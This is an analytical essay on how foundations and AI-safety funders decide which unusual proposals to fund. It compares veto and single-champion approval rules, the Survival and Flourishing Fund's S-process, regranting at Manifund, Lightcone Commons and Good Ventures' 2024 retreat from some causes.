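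Their main counterexample is the Rockefeller Foundation's $42 million effort to promote impact investing, which aims at social benefits as well as profit. Rockefeller began without a formal theory of change and kept revising its plans with dozens of partners. Over four years, $6 billion of new capital went into such investments. Kania, Kramer and Russell attribute three quarters of it to Rockefeller, or more than $100 for every dollar the foundation spent. This is odd, because they argue against attributing outcomes to a single funder. Their criticism also doesn't fit the parasitologist very well, because her research is closer to developing a vaccine, which they think strategic philanthropy handles well.

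In 2016 Harvey published "Why I Regret Pushing Strategic Philanthropy", which Nonprofit AF quotes at length. He wrote that the approach can create "delusions of omniscience" in program officers, who start to think of themselves as the source of ideas and use their power to impose plans on grantees who know more. Officers who think they already have the answer have little use for unusual proposals from others. Harvey still supported strategic philanthropy, however. Nonprofit Quarterly complained that he had admitted only that other people applied a well-intentioned idea badly, and in *Grants Can Create Dysfunction at Charities*, Brest and Harvey still call a strong strategy essential.

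Kramer went further in 2024, when he and Steve Phillips, a political writer and donor, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that strategic philanthropy had been "astonishingly ineffective" against society's most urgent problems. They proposed giving poor people cash and political power instead. They noted that American giving rose from $55 billion in 1980 to $485 billion in 2022 while the poverty rate hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because by their own account nearly two thirds of the money goes to religion, universities, the arts, medical research and work abroad, and poverty might have risen without the rest.

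Buchanan (2024), in *Here We Go Again (and Again and Again)*, complains that Kramer keeps announcing a new model for everyone, and argues that the fault lies in badly designed strategies rather than in having a strategy. Ruth Levine, a longtime grantmaker, thinks people use the term too loosely for it to mean anything (*Friday Notes, May 31, 2024*). Both point out that cash transfers can be part of a strategy, as do Jodi Nelson and Fay Twersky in a reply in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

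Brest's defence is more useful on risk. He asks funders to weigh a grant's expected value against its cost, even when they can't put figures on either. At a conference in 2014, the British academic James Wilsdon attacked foundations, including Hewlett, for spending half a billion dollars on climate campaigns, in Congress and at the Copenhagen summit, that had "at best a 5-10 percent chance of success". Brest had openly said the odds were very low. At a 10 percent chance of success, the campaigns were worth the money if success would do more than $5 billion of good, and at 5 percent if it would do more than $10 billion. Limits on greenhouse gases could plausibly do far more good than that.

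Brest also lists marriage equality, criminal justice and global poverty as long shots that strategic foundations have supported. These examples refute the claim that such foundations never take big risks, but they don't show how many unusual proposals were dropped along the way. A trustee can grasp the importance of each of these causes in a sentence, even if success is unlikely. The parasitologist has a harder task because she must explain why her odd observation matters at all. Brest also admits that nobody has tested whether strategic philanthropy does more good than other approaches, and that the case for it rests on belief.

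### Grants that are hard to defend in public

Open Philanthropy ran into a related problem because it published the reasons for its grants. In 2016 Karnofsky feared that staff would avoid grants if the case for them looked too hard to make in the public write-up. The problem was worst when the reasons were complicated and came from many conversations and sources. His example was policy on recessions and inflation, where staff had formed their views over years of discussion with experts. Karnofsky thought the difficulty of explaining the subject helped keep other funders away, which made it more attractive. A funder that backs only what it can easily explain will therefore tend to choose fields that already have plenty of money.

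Karnofsky's remedy was to separate the decision to make a grant from its publication. Staff recommended grants in internal write-ups, which other staff turned into public ones once the decision-makers had approved the basic ideas. He wanted the public version to set out the main pros and cons, the key premises and the process, but accepted that many readers would finish it unconvinced.

This removes only one reason for caution. The officer still knows that a public page will name the grantee, and still has to persuade decision-makers who know less about the field. In 2017 Karnofsky described another experiment, the "50/40/10" rule, meant to address the second problem. He and Cari Tuna wanted to understand and feel excited about at least half of an officer's grants. For another 40 percent, they only needed to see how someone who knew more might be excited. They would defer entirely on the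 last 10 percent, provided the possible harm was manageable. An officer with 20 grants could therefore make two that neither Karnofsky nor Tuna saw any case for, and the parasitologist's study might be one of them.

The rule depends on choosing trustworthy officers, which Karnofsky concedes is hard. He also admits that officers with so much freedom may favour people they know. He gives no figures on whether either change led staff to propose more unusual grants.

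### Evidence before a grant and learning after it

A funder that stops asking for evidence can easily mistake conviction for knowledge. The parasitologist may be wrong about her villagers. Perhaps they sleep somewhere cooler, with fewer mosquitoes, and ten years of observation have only made her more confident in her mistake. Karnofsky acknowledges that his own approach carries a real risk of overconfidence, and Brest thinks relying on intuition without data is at least as dangerous as the reverse.

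Trust between insiders can also fail. *In Numbers We Trust*, an *Issues in Science and Technology* review of Theodore Porter's book, contrasts America's open, quantitative style of regulation with Britain's closed, informal one. It attributes Britain's mad cow disease epidemic largely to government complacency, including the failure to keep a database of affected cattle and herds.

Some funders pay to find out whether popular ideas work. In its *Evidence & Evaluation Requests for Proposals*, Arnold Ventures invites researchers to measure the effects of social policies, sometimes with randomised trials, and promises to identify "what works — and what doesn't". Such a funder has to accept disappointing results, so rigorous evaluation is compatible with a willingness to fail. But Arnold Ventures' current call on schools asks for policies that are already "politically viable", which would exclude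 an idea that most legislators find absurd.

Much of the damage comes from demanding evidence too early. Take an untested programme that costs $10 million and has a 10 percent chance of doing $60 million worth of good. Funding all of it at once loses $4 million on average. Now suppose that spending the first $1 million would show whether it works, and that the foundation pays the other $9 million only if it does. The average result is then

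0.10 × (60 − 10) − 0.90 × 1 = 4.1,

a gain of $4.1 million. A foundation that insists on proof before it pays for anything gets zero, unless someone else pays for the test. The same small trial is valuable after a first grant and an obstacle if the applicant has to produce it beforehand.

The Edna McConnell Clark Foundation, which helped youth organisations grow, worked roughly in this way. According to Brest, it chose most of its grantees on the basis of "apparent effectiveness", meaning anecdotes, a good local reputation and a sound theory. It expected them to collect rigorous data over the three to six years of the first grant, and it helped pay for the data collection. Organisations could eventually progress to randomised trials. The foundation did, however, want a clear strategy from the start, which would have excluded the parasitologist.

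Learning afterwards costs money too. Twersky, then at Hewlett, warns in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Strategic Philanthropy and the Risk of Certainty* that constantly measuring and adjusting is expensive, slow and hard to do well. Brest judges evaluation by whether anyone is likely to use the information to improve their work. That rules out a final report that nobody reads, but may justify a candid account of a failed grant if other funders learn from it.

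When results are a decade away, a foundation needs something else to judge in the meantime. Brest cites advice from Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt on political campaigns, where plans can suddenly collapse or hopeless causes win. They suggest evaluating the advocates rather than each act of advocacy, by asking how well they read events and adapt. A foundation could treat the parasitologist similarly. After a year, it could ask what had surprised her, which explanations she had ruled out and whether other specialists found her reasoning sound. Her answers wouldn't show whether her work would lead to a drug, but they would help the foundation judge whether she was careful or stubborn, and she could give them without finishing her 400 samples.

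## How many people must agree to a grant

If the parasitologist gets past the forms and her original idea reaches the people who decide, her chances of getting a grant depend on how many of them have to like it.

### Five reviewers and three rules

Imagine five reviewers who judge every proposal separately. Her study is good but odd, so each of them has a 30 percent chance of backing it. "Good" here means worth funding at its odds, since it will still probably fail. Each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of backing a bad proposal and a 90 percent chance of backing a good one of a familiar kind. If p is the chance that one reviewer backs a project, the foundation funds it with probability

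- p⁵ if all five must agree,
- 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ if at least three must agree,
- 1 − (1 − p)⁵ if one supporter is enough, which is the single-champion rule.

| Rule | Familiar good project | Unusual good project | Bad project |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 59% | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| At least three must agree | 99% | 16% | 0.9% |
| One supporter is enough | over 99.9% | 83% | 41% |

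A foundation that requires unanimity still funds most of the familiar good projects, so its trustees could see a steady flow of sound grants and never suspect that they turn down nearly every unusual one. Under the single-champion rule, the parasitologist has an 83 percent chance of being funded, but the foundation also funds two out of five bad proposals.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two approval rules in the 1980s. In what they called a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, any one reviewer can approve it, so an applicant rejected by one can try another. A hierarchy rejects more good projects than a polyarchy but accepts fewer bad ones. The better choice depends on how common good projects are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

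In a hypothetical pool of 10 unusual good projects and 100 bad ones, each asking for $1 million, majority voting funds an average of 1.6 good projects and 0.9 bad ones. The single-champion rule funds 8.3 good ones and 41 bad ones. If the bad projects achieve nothing, the single-champion rule does better than majority voting only when a good project achieves more than about 7 times as much as $1 million would elsewhere. If each bad project does $2 million worth of harm, that threshold rises to 19 times. The rule therefore suits a funder looking for enormous successes in a field where failures are mostly harmless.

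Funding every project that at least one reviewer supports costs $49 million in this example, compared with $2.5 million for majority voting. Support from only one reviewer is also weak evidence that a project is good. About 10 percent of the projects that exactly one reviewer backs are good, hardly more than the 9 percent in the whole pool, because the four refusals almost cancel out the one approval. A foundation that uses this rule needs some way to tell whether a lone supporter knows something the others don't or is just easy to please.

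### Reviewers who think alike

Real reviewers read the same papers, know the same people and talk to one another. Suppose that half the time all five reviewers share one opinion, and the rest of the time they judge independently. The unusual good project then has a 15 percent chance of funding under unanimity, 23 percent under majority voting and 57 percent if one champion is enough. The bad project's chances are about 5, 5 and 25 percent. If the reviewers always agreed, the choice of rule would make no difference.

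A foundation gets little from the single-champion rule unless its reviewers disagree. Discussion may help a champion persuade the others, but it may also lead the champion to drop a project to avoid an argument.

Under the single-champion rule, going from five independent reviewers to ten raises the share of unusual good projects that get funded from 83 percent to 97 percent, but it also raises the share of bad projects that get funded from 41 percent to 65 percent.

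### What a small staff changes

If an officer, a director and a board must each approve the parasitologist's study, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of approving it, her chance of funding is 2.7 percent. At a foundation where one person decides, her chance is 30 percent, which is eleven times higher but still far below the 83 percent she would have if any one of five reviewers could approve the grant. A small staff has fewer people who can veto the study, but also fewer who might champion it. She would do best with many small funders that each decide alone, because with five one-person foundations, as with the five reviewers, she needs only one approval.

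In 2016, Karnofsky was more optimistic about individuals pursuing ideas that excited them than about everyone first reaching a consensus. He thought a compromise among many people with different perspectives would usually be reasonable and defensible, but was unlikely to produce an extraordinary success. Adding approvers also makes it more likely that someone lacks the knowledge behind an unusual grant.

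Small teams can also answer quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports work on risks from AI and engineered pandemics, paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that its median response time was 29 days. The average grant was only about $37,000, and a quick answer may matter more than a thorough one to a researcher who needs a few months' salary. But the fund accepted 37 percent of applications, which implies it received nearly 900, or about 55 a month. A team of a few people can't learn much about each applicant at that rate.

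Some small funders reject projects they can't investigate thoroughly. ACX Grants, a programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025*, some of the rejected applications had great ideas, but the evaluators couldn't study them deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them. Unusual projects are more likely to be rejected for this reason because they take longer to understand.

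### Two signatures at Open Philanthropy

In 2016, Karnofsky and Tuna both had to approve Open Philanthropy's grants, but the long-term aim was for the best-informed person in each field to decide in practice. For example, Chloe Cockburn would largely determine the criminal justice grants, and Lewis Bollard the farm animal grants. Karnofsky and Tuna asked staff many questions but did not require them to explain all their thinking, and they planned to ask fewer questions as trust grew.

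We can therefore tell little from the number of signatures unless we also know how much the signers defer. The parasitologist would have had a 2.7 percent chance of approval if Karnofsky and Tuna had judged every proposal independently, and a 30 percent chance if they had always trusted the officer. Open Philanthropy was somewhere between the two, because its 50/40/10 rule left a tenth of each portfolio to the officer alone.

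In 2017 Karnofsky described three ways for a donor to delegate, using research on malaria treatments as an example. In a project-based approach, a program officer finds the research and tries to convince the donor that it will work. In a people-based approach, the donor trusts the officer and may not know the details of the research. In a process-based approach, a panel rates proposals against fixed criteria and a formula combines the ratings, as at the US National Institutes of Health.

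Averaging scores disadvantages proposals that divide a panel. If two reviewers give the parasitologist 10 out of 10 and the others give her 3, 2 and 2, her proposal averages 5.4 and loses to one that all five rate at 6. Karnofsky thought that process-based approaches could be excellent for funders who want to avoid seeming unfair or supporting low-quality work, but he preferred to rely on people for hits-based giving.

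The right people are hard to choose, and a donor who simply looks for impressive ones will tend to pick those who have already succeeded, in already popular fields. Karnofsky wanted officers who would decide as he and Tuna would with more time and expertise, and he questioned them about particular projects partly to find out whether they did. When a question was hard to resolve, he tended to defer to whoever knew most about it.

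Karnofsky left the organisation in April 2024, so Coefficient Giving no longer relies on the same pair of signatures.

### One reviewer and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that did mathematical research on AI safety, are a useful test of how much one enthusiast can matter. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, although its technical advisers and outside reviewers were mostly unimpressed by the research. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year.

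Between the two grants, a well-regarded machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy cited the review as a major reason for the larger grant. Most of its advisers remained sceptical, but the review made it more plausible that MIRI's research could be extremely valuable.

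Still, the reviewer had no power to approve grants, and Open Philanthropy said it would not normally make such a grant based on one review. It already respected MIRI's thinking about AI risk. By 2017 it had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's whole approach. The first grant, of $500,000, came before the enthusiastic review, so the review helps explain the size of the second grant but not the initial decision to fund MIRI. A majority vote among the technical advisers would probably have rejected both grants.

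### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from early Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, uses software to apply the single-champion rule. Its S-process relies on outside evaluators called recommenders. Tallinn chooses them partly for their different perspectives and partly at random, so they should be less likely to make the same mistakes.

A recommender doesn't vote yes or no on an applicant, but draws a curve for how useful each further dollar would be. It has three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between. If the curve is a straight line, the value of the next dollar is

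v(x) = v₀(1 − x/m),

where v₀ is the value of the first dollar, x is the money the applicant has received so far in the round, and m is the amount at which more money becomes useless. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, according to how much money he would trust each of them with. The software then hands out the budget in steps of $1,000. At each step it picks the recommender whom Tallinn's curves rank highest, and gives the money to the applicant whom that recommender currently values most.

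In an invented run, Tallinn gives away $800,000 in steps of $100,000. He trusts Ana and Ben equally, so they take turns. Ana values a laboratory's first dollar at 10 and thinks it can use $500,000. She values a training course's first dollar at 5 and thinks it can use $250,000. Ben values the parasitologist's first dollar at 9 and thinks she can use $300,000. He also values the laboratory's first dollar at 4, with a limit of $400,000. Ana sees no value in the parasitologist's study, and Ben sees none in the course.

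| Turn | Who chooses | Recipient | Value of the next dollar | Recipient's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Laboratory | 10 | $100,000 |
| 2 | Ben | Parasitologist | 9 | $100,000 |
| 3 | Ana | Laboratory | 8 | $200,000 |
| 4 | Ben | Parasitologist | 6 | $200,000 |
| 5 | Ana | Laboratory | 6 | $300,000 |
| 6 | Ben | Parasitologist | 3 | $300,000 |
| 7 | Ana | Course | 5 | $100,000 |
| 8 | Ben | Laboratory | 1 | $400,000 |

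The parasitologist gets as much as Ben thinks she can use, even though Ana would have given her nothing. If both had to agree, only the laboratory would get any money. If Tallinn trusted Ana with $600,000 and Ben with $200,000, the parasitologist would still get $200,000. Ana can try to change Ben's mind, but she can't veto the grant.

One weakness of a plain single-champion rule is that a recommender who mildly likes a hundred bad projects can get them all funded. Limited budgets prevent this, because a champion has to prefer a project to everything else still open. But the process depends on recommenders not understating how much they like a project. Ben might be tempted to do this with the laboratory, so that Ana pays for it and he can save his money for projects she dislikes.

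### What the fund has paid for

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone likes. In 2024, twelve recommenders worked in three groups, with six people in the main track and three each in the "fairness" and "freedom" tracks. Of the 80 grants on the published list, 54 had money from only one track. The other tracks did not necessarily dislike those projects. They may have run out of money or seen that another track had already given enough. Each track also had several recommenders, so a grant from one track may have had more than one supporter.

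The Charter Cities Institute received $119,000, all through the freedom track, even though two recommenders publicly disowned its grant. MIRI's $54,000 also came entirely through that track.

The 2024 round also had an artificial recommender whose curves were the average of everyone else's. It accounted for $1.69 million of the $19 million recommended. Three organisations, including the Future Society, received money through this average but none from any track, perhaps because many people liked them somewhat but they were nobody's favourite. A funder that relies only on champions would probably miss such projects.

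The amounts have grown, though the rounds aren't strictly comparable.

| Round | Amount |
|---|---|
| One round in 2021 | $9.6 million |
| Second half of 2023 | $21.3 million |
| 2024 | $19.9 million |
| 2025 | $34.3 million |
| 2026 (forecast) | $20 million to $40 million |

The 2023 total includes $9.62 million from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund added at Tallinn's request. The 2025 figure, from the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), was well above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected. It includes pledges to match donations from others, so some of the money depended on grantees finding other donors. The forecast for 2026 comes from Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that operates the fund.

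### What the S-process still rewards

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been a recommender four times, published a long account of his first round in 2021. He praised the other recommenders' effort and honesty, but his advice to applicants suggests that strange ideas were hard to get funded. He told applicants to fit into an existing cause, have an impact story that is easy to follow, know insiders and avoid associations that make people uncomfortable. He thought this was what worked, although he did not want applicants to behave this way.

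Part of the reason was that the round had more money than obviously good places to put it. Any one recommender with the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it. An applicant therefore only had to persuade one person that the project was better than keeping the money. Mowshowitz compared this to a series of filters, which conventional applicants pass through more easily. Most of the money went to organisations that described themselves as part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.

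Mowshowitz also advised applicants to ask for a lot of money, because the formula gives larger grants to projects that ask for more. Suppose the first dollar to each of two projects is worth 10, but one applicant says it can use $1 million and the other $100,000. If the recommender's money runs out when the next dollar is worth 4, the first project gets $600,000 and the second $60,000. Recommenders can adjust the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they did not adjust it enough.

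Removing the veto doesn't make reviewers want unusual projects. If each of five reviewers has only a 1 percent chance of liking an odd idea, it has less than a 5 percent chance of being funded, even when one supporter is enough. Recommenders who share a social circle may all overlook the same outsider.

Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the fund now had much better opportunities to choose from, and that he would happily have given his choices vastly more money than the round had. With real competition for money, strong enthusiasm should count for more than it did in 2021.

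### Two hundred applications in thirty hours

The number of proposals also grew, from about 120 in 2025 to about 200 in 2026. The fund told its recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, which comes to nine minutes per proposal. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours in every round, sometimes several times that, and thought the process "was clearly breaking down".

Another recommender from that round wrote a harsher account, *SFF is very suboptimal*. One task was to glance at nearly all the applications in an hour, about 20 seconds each, and rate each for interest. This recommender probably read none in full, and colleagues often relied on AI summaries. Applicants waited five months for a decision.

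The curves also caused problems. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed some of them after a colleague objected. A participant who may have been that recommender replied that the figure made more sense in context. If people don't understand what their curves imply, the software will act on preferences they don't have.

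The fund's staff disputed some of this, saying that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and that the software let them divide up the work. Thirty hours spread over 50 proposals is 36 minutes each, which is enough to check a familiar organisation but not much for the parasitologist. The critic still thought the fund was clearly worth having, and guessed that its grants did more than half as much good as a better system could have done with the same budget.

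The fund has a faster route for urgent cases, in which people it calls speculators can approve early grants. They approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. By default, an applicant now needs one of these early grants to be considered in the main round, although recommenders can let in applicants without one. This requirement helps the fund handle a large number of proposals, but it also adds a stage at which an unusual applicant can fail.

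### Giving budgets to outsiders

Regranting extends the single-champion rule by giving outside individuals their own budgets. The funder doesn't need to hire anyone, and regrantors can find projects through their own work and friendships.

The FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues financed, tried this in 2022 and kept its regrantors' names private to stop applicants from treating friends and colleagues as sources of money. The secrecy may not have worked. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, repeats second-hand stories about groups of friends performing for regrantors, and about one regrantor who gave money to people they found attractive. The stories include no names or amounts, and they don't show how common such behaviour was. But when one person's approval is enough, an applicant gains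 a lot by charming that person, and few people are in a position to notice if the budget is private.

Austin Chen of Manifund, a nonprofit that has run a regranting programme for AI safety since 2023, answered Young in the same discussion. He respected the reasons for secrecy but doubted that it had worked. He also thought the main mistakes of 2022 were failures to make good grants. Manifund publishes its regrantors' names, which makes favouritism easier to spot but also lets every applicant know whom to court.

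According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. If an applicant could approach all 13, and each independently had a 10 percent chance of backing a bad project, the project would have a 75 percent chance of finding a supporter. If each had a 30 percent chance of backing the unusual good project, it would have a 99 percent chance. Regrantors' limited budgets and their habit of consulting colleagues reduce both figures. Joel Becker was the only regrantor behind a $150,000 grant to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney, but he wrote on Manifund's website that colleagues had heavily influenced his view.

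Manifund makes its case with its best results. In October 2023 Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness who would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. A foundation with several layers of approval could easily have spent more than $7,200 in staff time deciding whether to make the grant.

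The largest claimed success is Timaeus, a research group that got its first funding, $143,000, from four Manifund regrantors in 2023. It later merged with an organisation called Resolution and shared in a $160 million grant, Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety. Manifund calculates that if its early grant had bought shares, they would now be worth $7.6 million, or 53 times as much. That is more than the $5.2 million its regranting programme has had available in total.

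The calculation is a poor measure of good done because it counts how much a later funder paid rather than what the research achieved. If Coefficient Giving's grant was a mistake, Manifund's figure would still count it as a success. Timaeus might also have found its first funding elsewhere. Four regrantors supported Timaeus, so it is weaker evidence for the single-champion rule than Long's grant is.

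Manifund also argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. This is plausible for someone who knows a few excellent researchers whom no foundation has noticed. The argument applies less to that person's second or third $100,000, when the obvious choices have run out and strangers have begun to send proposals.

### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, launched a platform that lets any number of funders use a version of the S-process. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the largest funders. The Long-Term Future Fund and another fund for AI safety each planned to contribute about $2 million.

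Funders can choose projects themselves or follow evaluators they trust, and no funder or evaluator can block another's grant. When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder with $2 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and another with $1 million wants to give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The larger funder therefore pays about $67,000 and the smaller one about $83,000. If only one funder backs the parasitologist, that funder has to pay for her whole study.

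Habryka also tried to reduce the work for evaluators. They can ignore applications outside their fields, as Mowshowitz, who agreed to be an evaluator, planned to do. The basic application has only four questions, which makes it easier for applicants. But because the form is short and evaluators can choose what to read, some proposals may never get serious consideration from anyone.

For urgent cases, funders can give "direct grantors" a budget to spend immediately without anyone else's approval. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the evaluators in the next round also decide to fund it, the $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. If they give it nothing, the grantor usually has $10,000 less to spend. This limits how much a careless grantor can waste. It also encourages grantors to guess what the evaluators will like, though one keen evaluator can be enough to get a project funded.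 The funder decides how closely these grants are reviewed, if at all.

Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money funders give on their advice, so $1 million in grants earns an evaluator $20,000. The fee pays for work that many funders expect people to do for little pay. But an evaluator who advises a funder to keep the money for a later round earns nothing for that advice. Conflicts of interest are also hard to avoid in such a small field. Habryka has helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, and Lightcone waived its fees on that fund's contribution. The waiver removes a financial motive, but evaluators may still favour people they know.

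Lightcone Commons has decided the first-round grants, and Mowshowitz expected a second round to finish in January 2027. Some of the grants may look strange, but nobody can tell from a list of recipients whether the platform finds good projects that committees would have missed. Lightcone could help answer that by recording how many evaluators backed each grant and comparing the results a few years later.

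## What a living donor makes possible, and what one can withdraw

Platforms like Lightcone Commons help funders choose grants, but the money has to come from donors. In AI safety, much of it has come from living donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz, who made their own fortunes and still decide how to give them away, or can overrule the people who do.

A living donor may remove much of the blame that makes program officers cautious. An officer whose grant fails has lost someone else's money and has to explain this to a superior, but a donor has no superior. In the credit-and-blame model, a donor who expects no blame for a failure will choose a long shot over a safe grant whenever the long shot has the higher expected value.

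The donor also bears the loss when a grant fails, though less literally than an investor does. Money in a foundation no longer belongs to the donor, but the donor loses the chance to spend it on another cause.

A donor who controls the board can also immediately change what the foundation works on, within charity law. Later trustees often have to guess what a dead founder would have wanted. In the invented timber family, the son was sure his parents would have hated a grant to an environmental group, but they were dead and no one could ask them.

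Good Ventures began in 2011 without a fixed cause. In *A Letter From Our Founders*, Moskovitz and Tuna recall that most people told them to follow their passions, which didn't get them very far. Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, interviewed hundreds of people instead. A conversation with Karnofsky about iodised salt, which cheaply prevents a common cause of intellectual disability, made the couple wonder how many similar problems they had never heard of. Four years after starting the foundation, they were funding work on AI risk. Trustees of a fund for children's hospitals would have struggled to justify such grants under its stated purpose.

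The same freedom lets a donor be timid. The donor's own name is on every grant, so a donor who dislikes embarrassment may refuse risky ones, and nobody can overrule the refusal.

### Founders and their successors

If living donors really are bolder, foundations should become more cautious once their founders have gone. The evidence on this is thin.

The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *The Collaborative Family Foundation* (2018) describes a first stage in which the founder alone carries the vision and the responsibility. Later the family has to agree on a purpose together. According to the centre's *Generations of Giving* (2018), that change was harder than the researchers had expected. The foundations had to redesign their governance and daily operations, and some avoided thinking about the founder's departure until it happened. This fits the idea that more people have to agree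 once a founder leaves, but it doesn't show whether the grants get safer. The National Center for Family Philanthropy (2019) cautions that the study was mainly about governance and continuity.

In *A Governance-Based Typology of Family Foundations* (2012), Lungeanu and Ward studied grants by the 200 largest independent foundations in the United States in 2007 and found that family foundations concentrated their giving more than others did. They also sorted family boards by generation, starting with the founder's, according to Kellogg Insight's *All in the Family*. Extra board members are usually relatives or friends, and the foundation may have to accommodate their different tastes to avoid conflict.

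They measured spread by entropy. If p is the share of a foundation's money that goes to one field, the score is the sum of p × ln(1/p) over all its fields. A foundation that gives everything to medicine scores 0, and one that divides its money equally among four fields scores about 1.39. The score measures focus, but a focused foundation can be very safe or very risky. A founder who pays only for hospital wings gets the same 0 as one who pays only for drug research with a 5 percent chance of success.

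A better study would follow the same foundations for ten years before and after the founder's death and compare how likely the projects they funded were to succeed. Researchers do not seem to have done this. Good Ventures can't provide that comparison because its founders are still in charge, but there is an unusually detailed record of how it changed course under a living donor, partly because Moskovitz argued about the change in public.

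### The decision of June 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes", or lines of work within its larger fields. Together they made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving and less than 10 percent of its giving in any one field. By default, it would also stop entering new causes for the time being. It said rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin", and that its leaders wanted to concentrate on work they believed in and had the energy to follow.

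The foundation apologised to the grantees and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work. The grantees had not missed a target, and a better evaluation would not have kept their funding. The foundation also admitted, as few funders do when they leave a field, that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of what it was dropping. A rough picture of the cuts comes mostly from the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024), a post on a forum for effective altruists.

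| Area | What people said about it |
|---|---|
| Research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern | Berger named it as a new area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore and Good Ventures would not fund |
| Wild animals, and farmed invertebrates such as shrimp | A commenter listed both, and Moskovitz used insect welfare as an example of work he wasn't convinced by |
| Gene editing | The same commenter listed it but didn't know whether this included human uses, such as preventing malaria |
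| Lightcone Infrastructure and related groups | Habryka said they could no longer get grants, and Moskovitz said he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy work, and research on humanity's long-term future | Berger named both in 2025, when Good Ventures became more open to them |

The cuts weren't meant to save money. For instance, the farm animal welfare budget stayed the same, and the money that had gone to invertebrates moved to other work in that field.

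Good Ventures made the decision itself rather than leaving Open Philanthropy to weigh the costs and benefits. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention, so program staff would face more constraints. Habryka claimed that program staff could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants, and called this a huge change. Berger accepted "non-trivial" but thought "huge" was a matter of judgement.

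Staff could still look for other donors. One anonymous commenter had heard that staff had been told simply to stop working on the dropped subjects. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy remained open to these areas if another funder wanted to pay, and asked interested donors to get in touch. A grantee whose money was about to run out would need such a donor to come forward in time.

### Reputation or attention

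In the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka said that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. According to Habryka, staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a good project's reputational risk now had to be obviously low, not just low.

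Habryka isn't neutral, since he runs Lightcone, which lost its funding, and he thinks Open Philanthropy's grants as a whole do more harm than good. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts linked to and read out at the end. Both the hosts and Habryka regretted that the podcast was so one-sided.

Moskovitz had already answered much of this in the 2024 discussion. He called "PR risk" too narrow a way to see the decision. He wrote that energy, attention, capacity for stress and political influence were all scarcer than money, and that every cause used up some of them. He had deferred to others for a long time as the foundation expanded, until it became too much.

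An invented example shows how this could lead a donor to drop good work. Suppose every area takes 40 hours of the donor's time a year. One area receives $100 million, and each dollar does 1.2 times as much good as it would elsewhere, so the gain is worth $20 million, or $500,000 for each hour. A more unusual area receives only $2 million, but each dollar does three times as much good as it would elsewhere, so the gain is worth $4 million, or $100,000 an hour. A donor who is short of time will drop the unusual area, though each dollar does much more good there.

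This works only if the donor has to spend those hours. One commenter asked why Good Ventures couldn't leave this to Open Philanthropy, as it already did with so much else. Moskovitz's comments suggest two reasons. Outsiders held him responsible for a grant no matter who had chosen it, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough. He had first tried to cut more selectively, but found that his impression of a grant when he made it did not predict well whether he would regret it.

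He also felt responsible for his grantees, apart from what anyone thought of him. He did not want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. His essay *The long journey to doing good better* says that utilitarianism often guides his giving, but that in daily life he mostly defers to side constraints, rules he keeps even when breaking them might produce a better result. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the groups around Lightcone "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

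That is an unusually plain statement that a funder is giving up expected value. Risk-averse funders give it up to make failure less likely, whereas Moskovitz did so to avoid responsibility for work he did not believe in. The difference may not matter to an applicant who is turned down.

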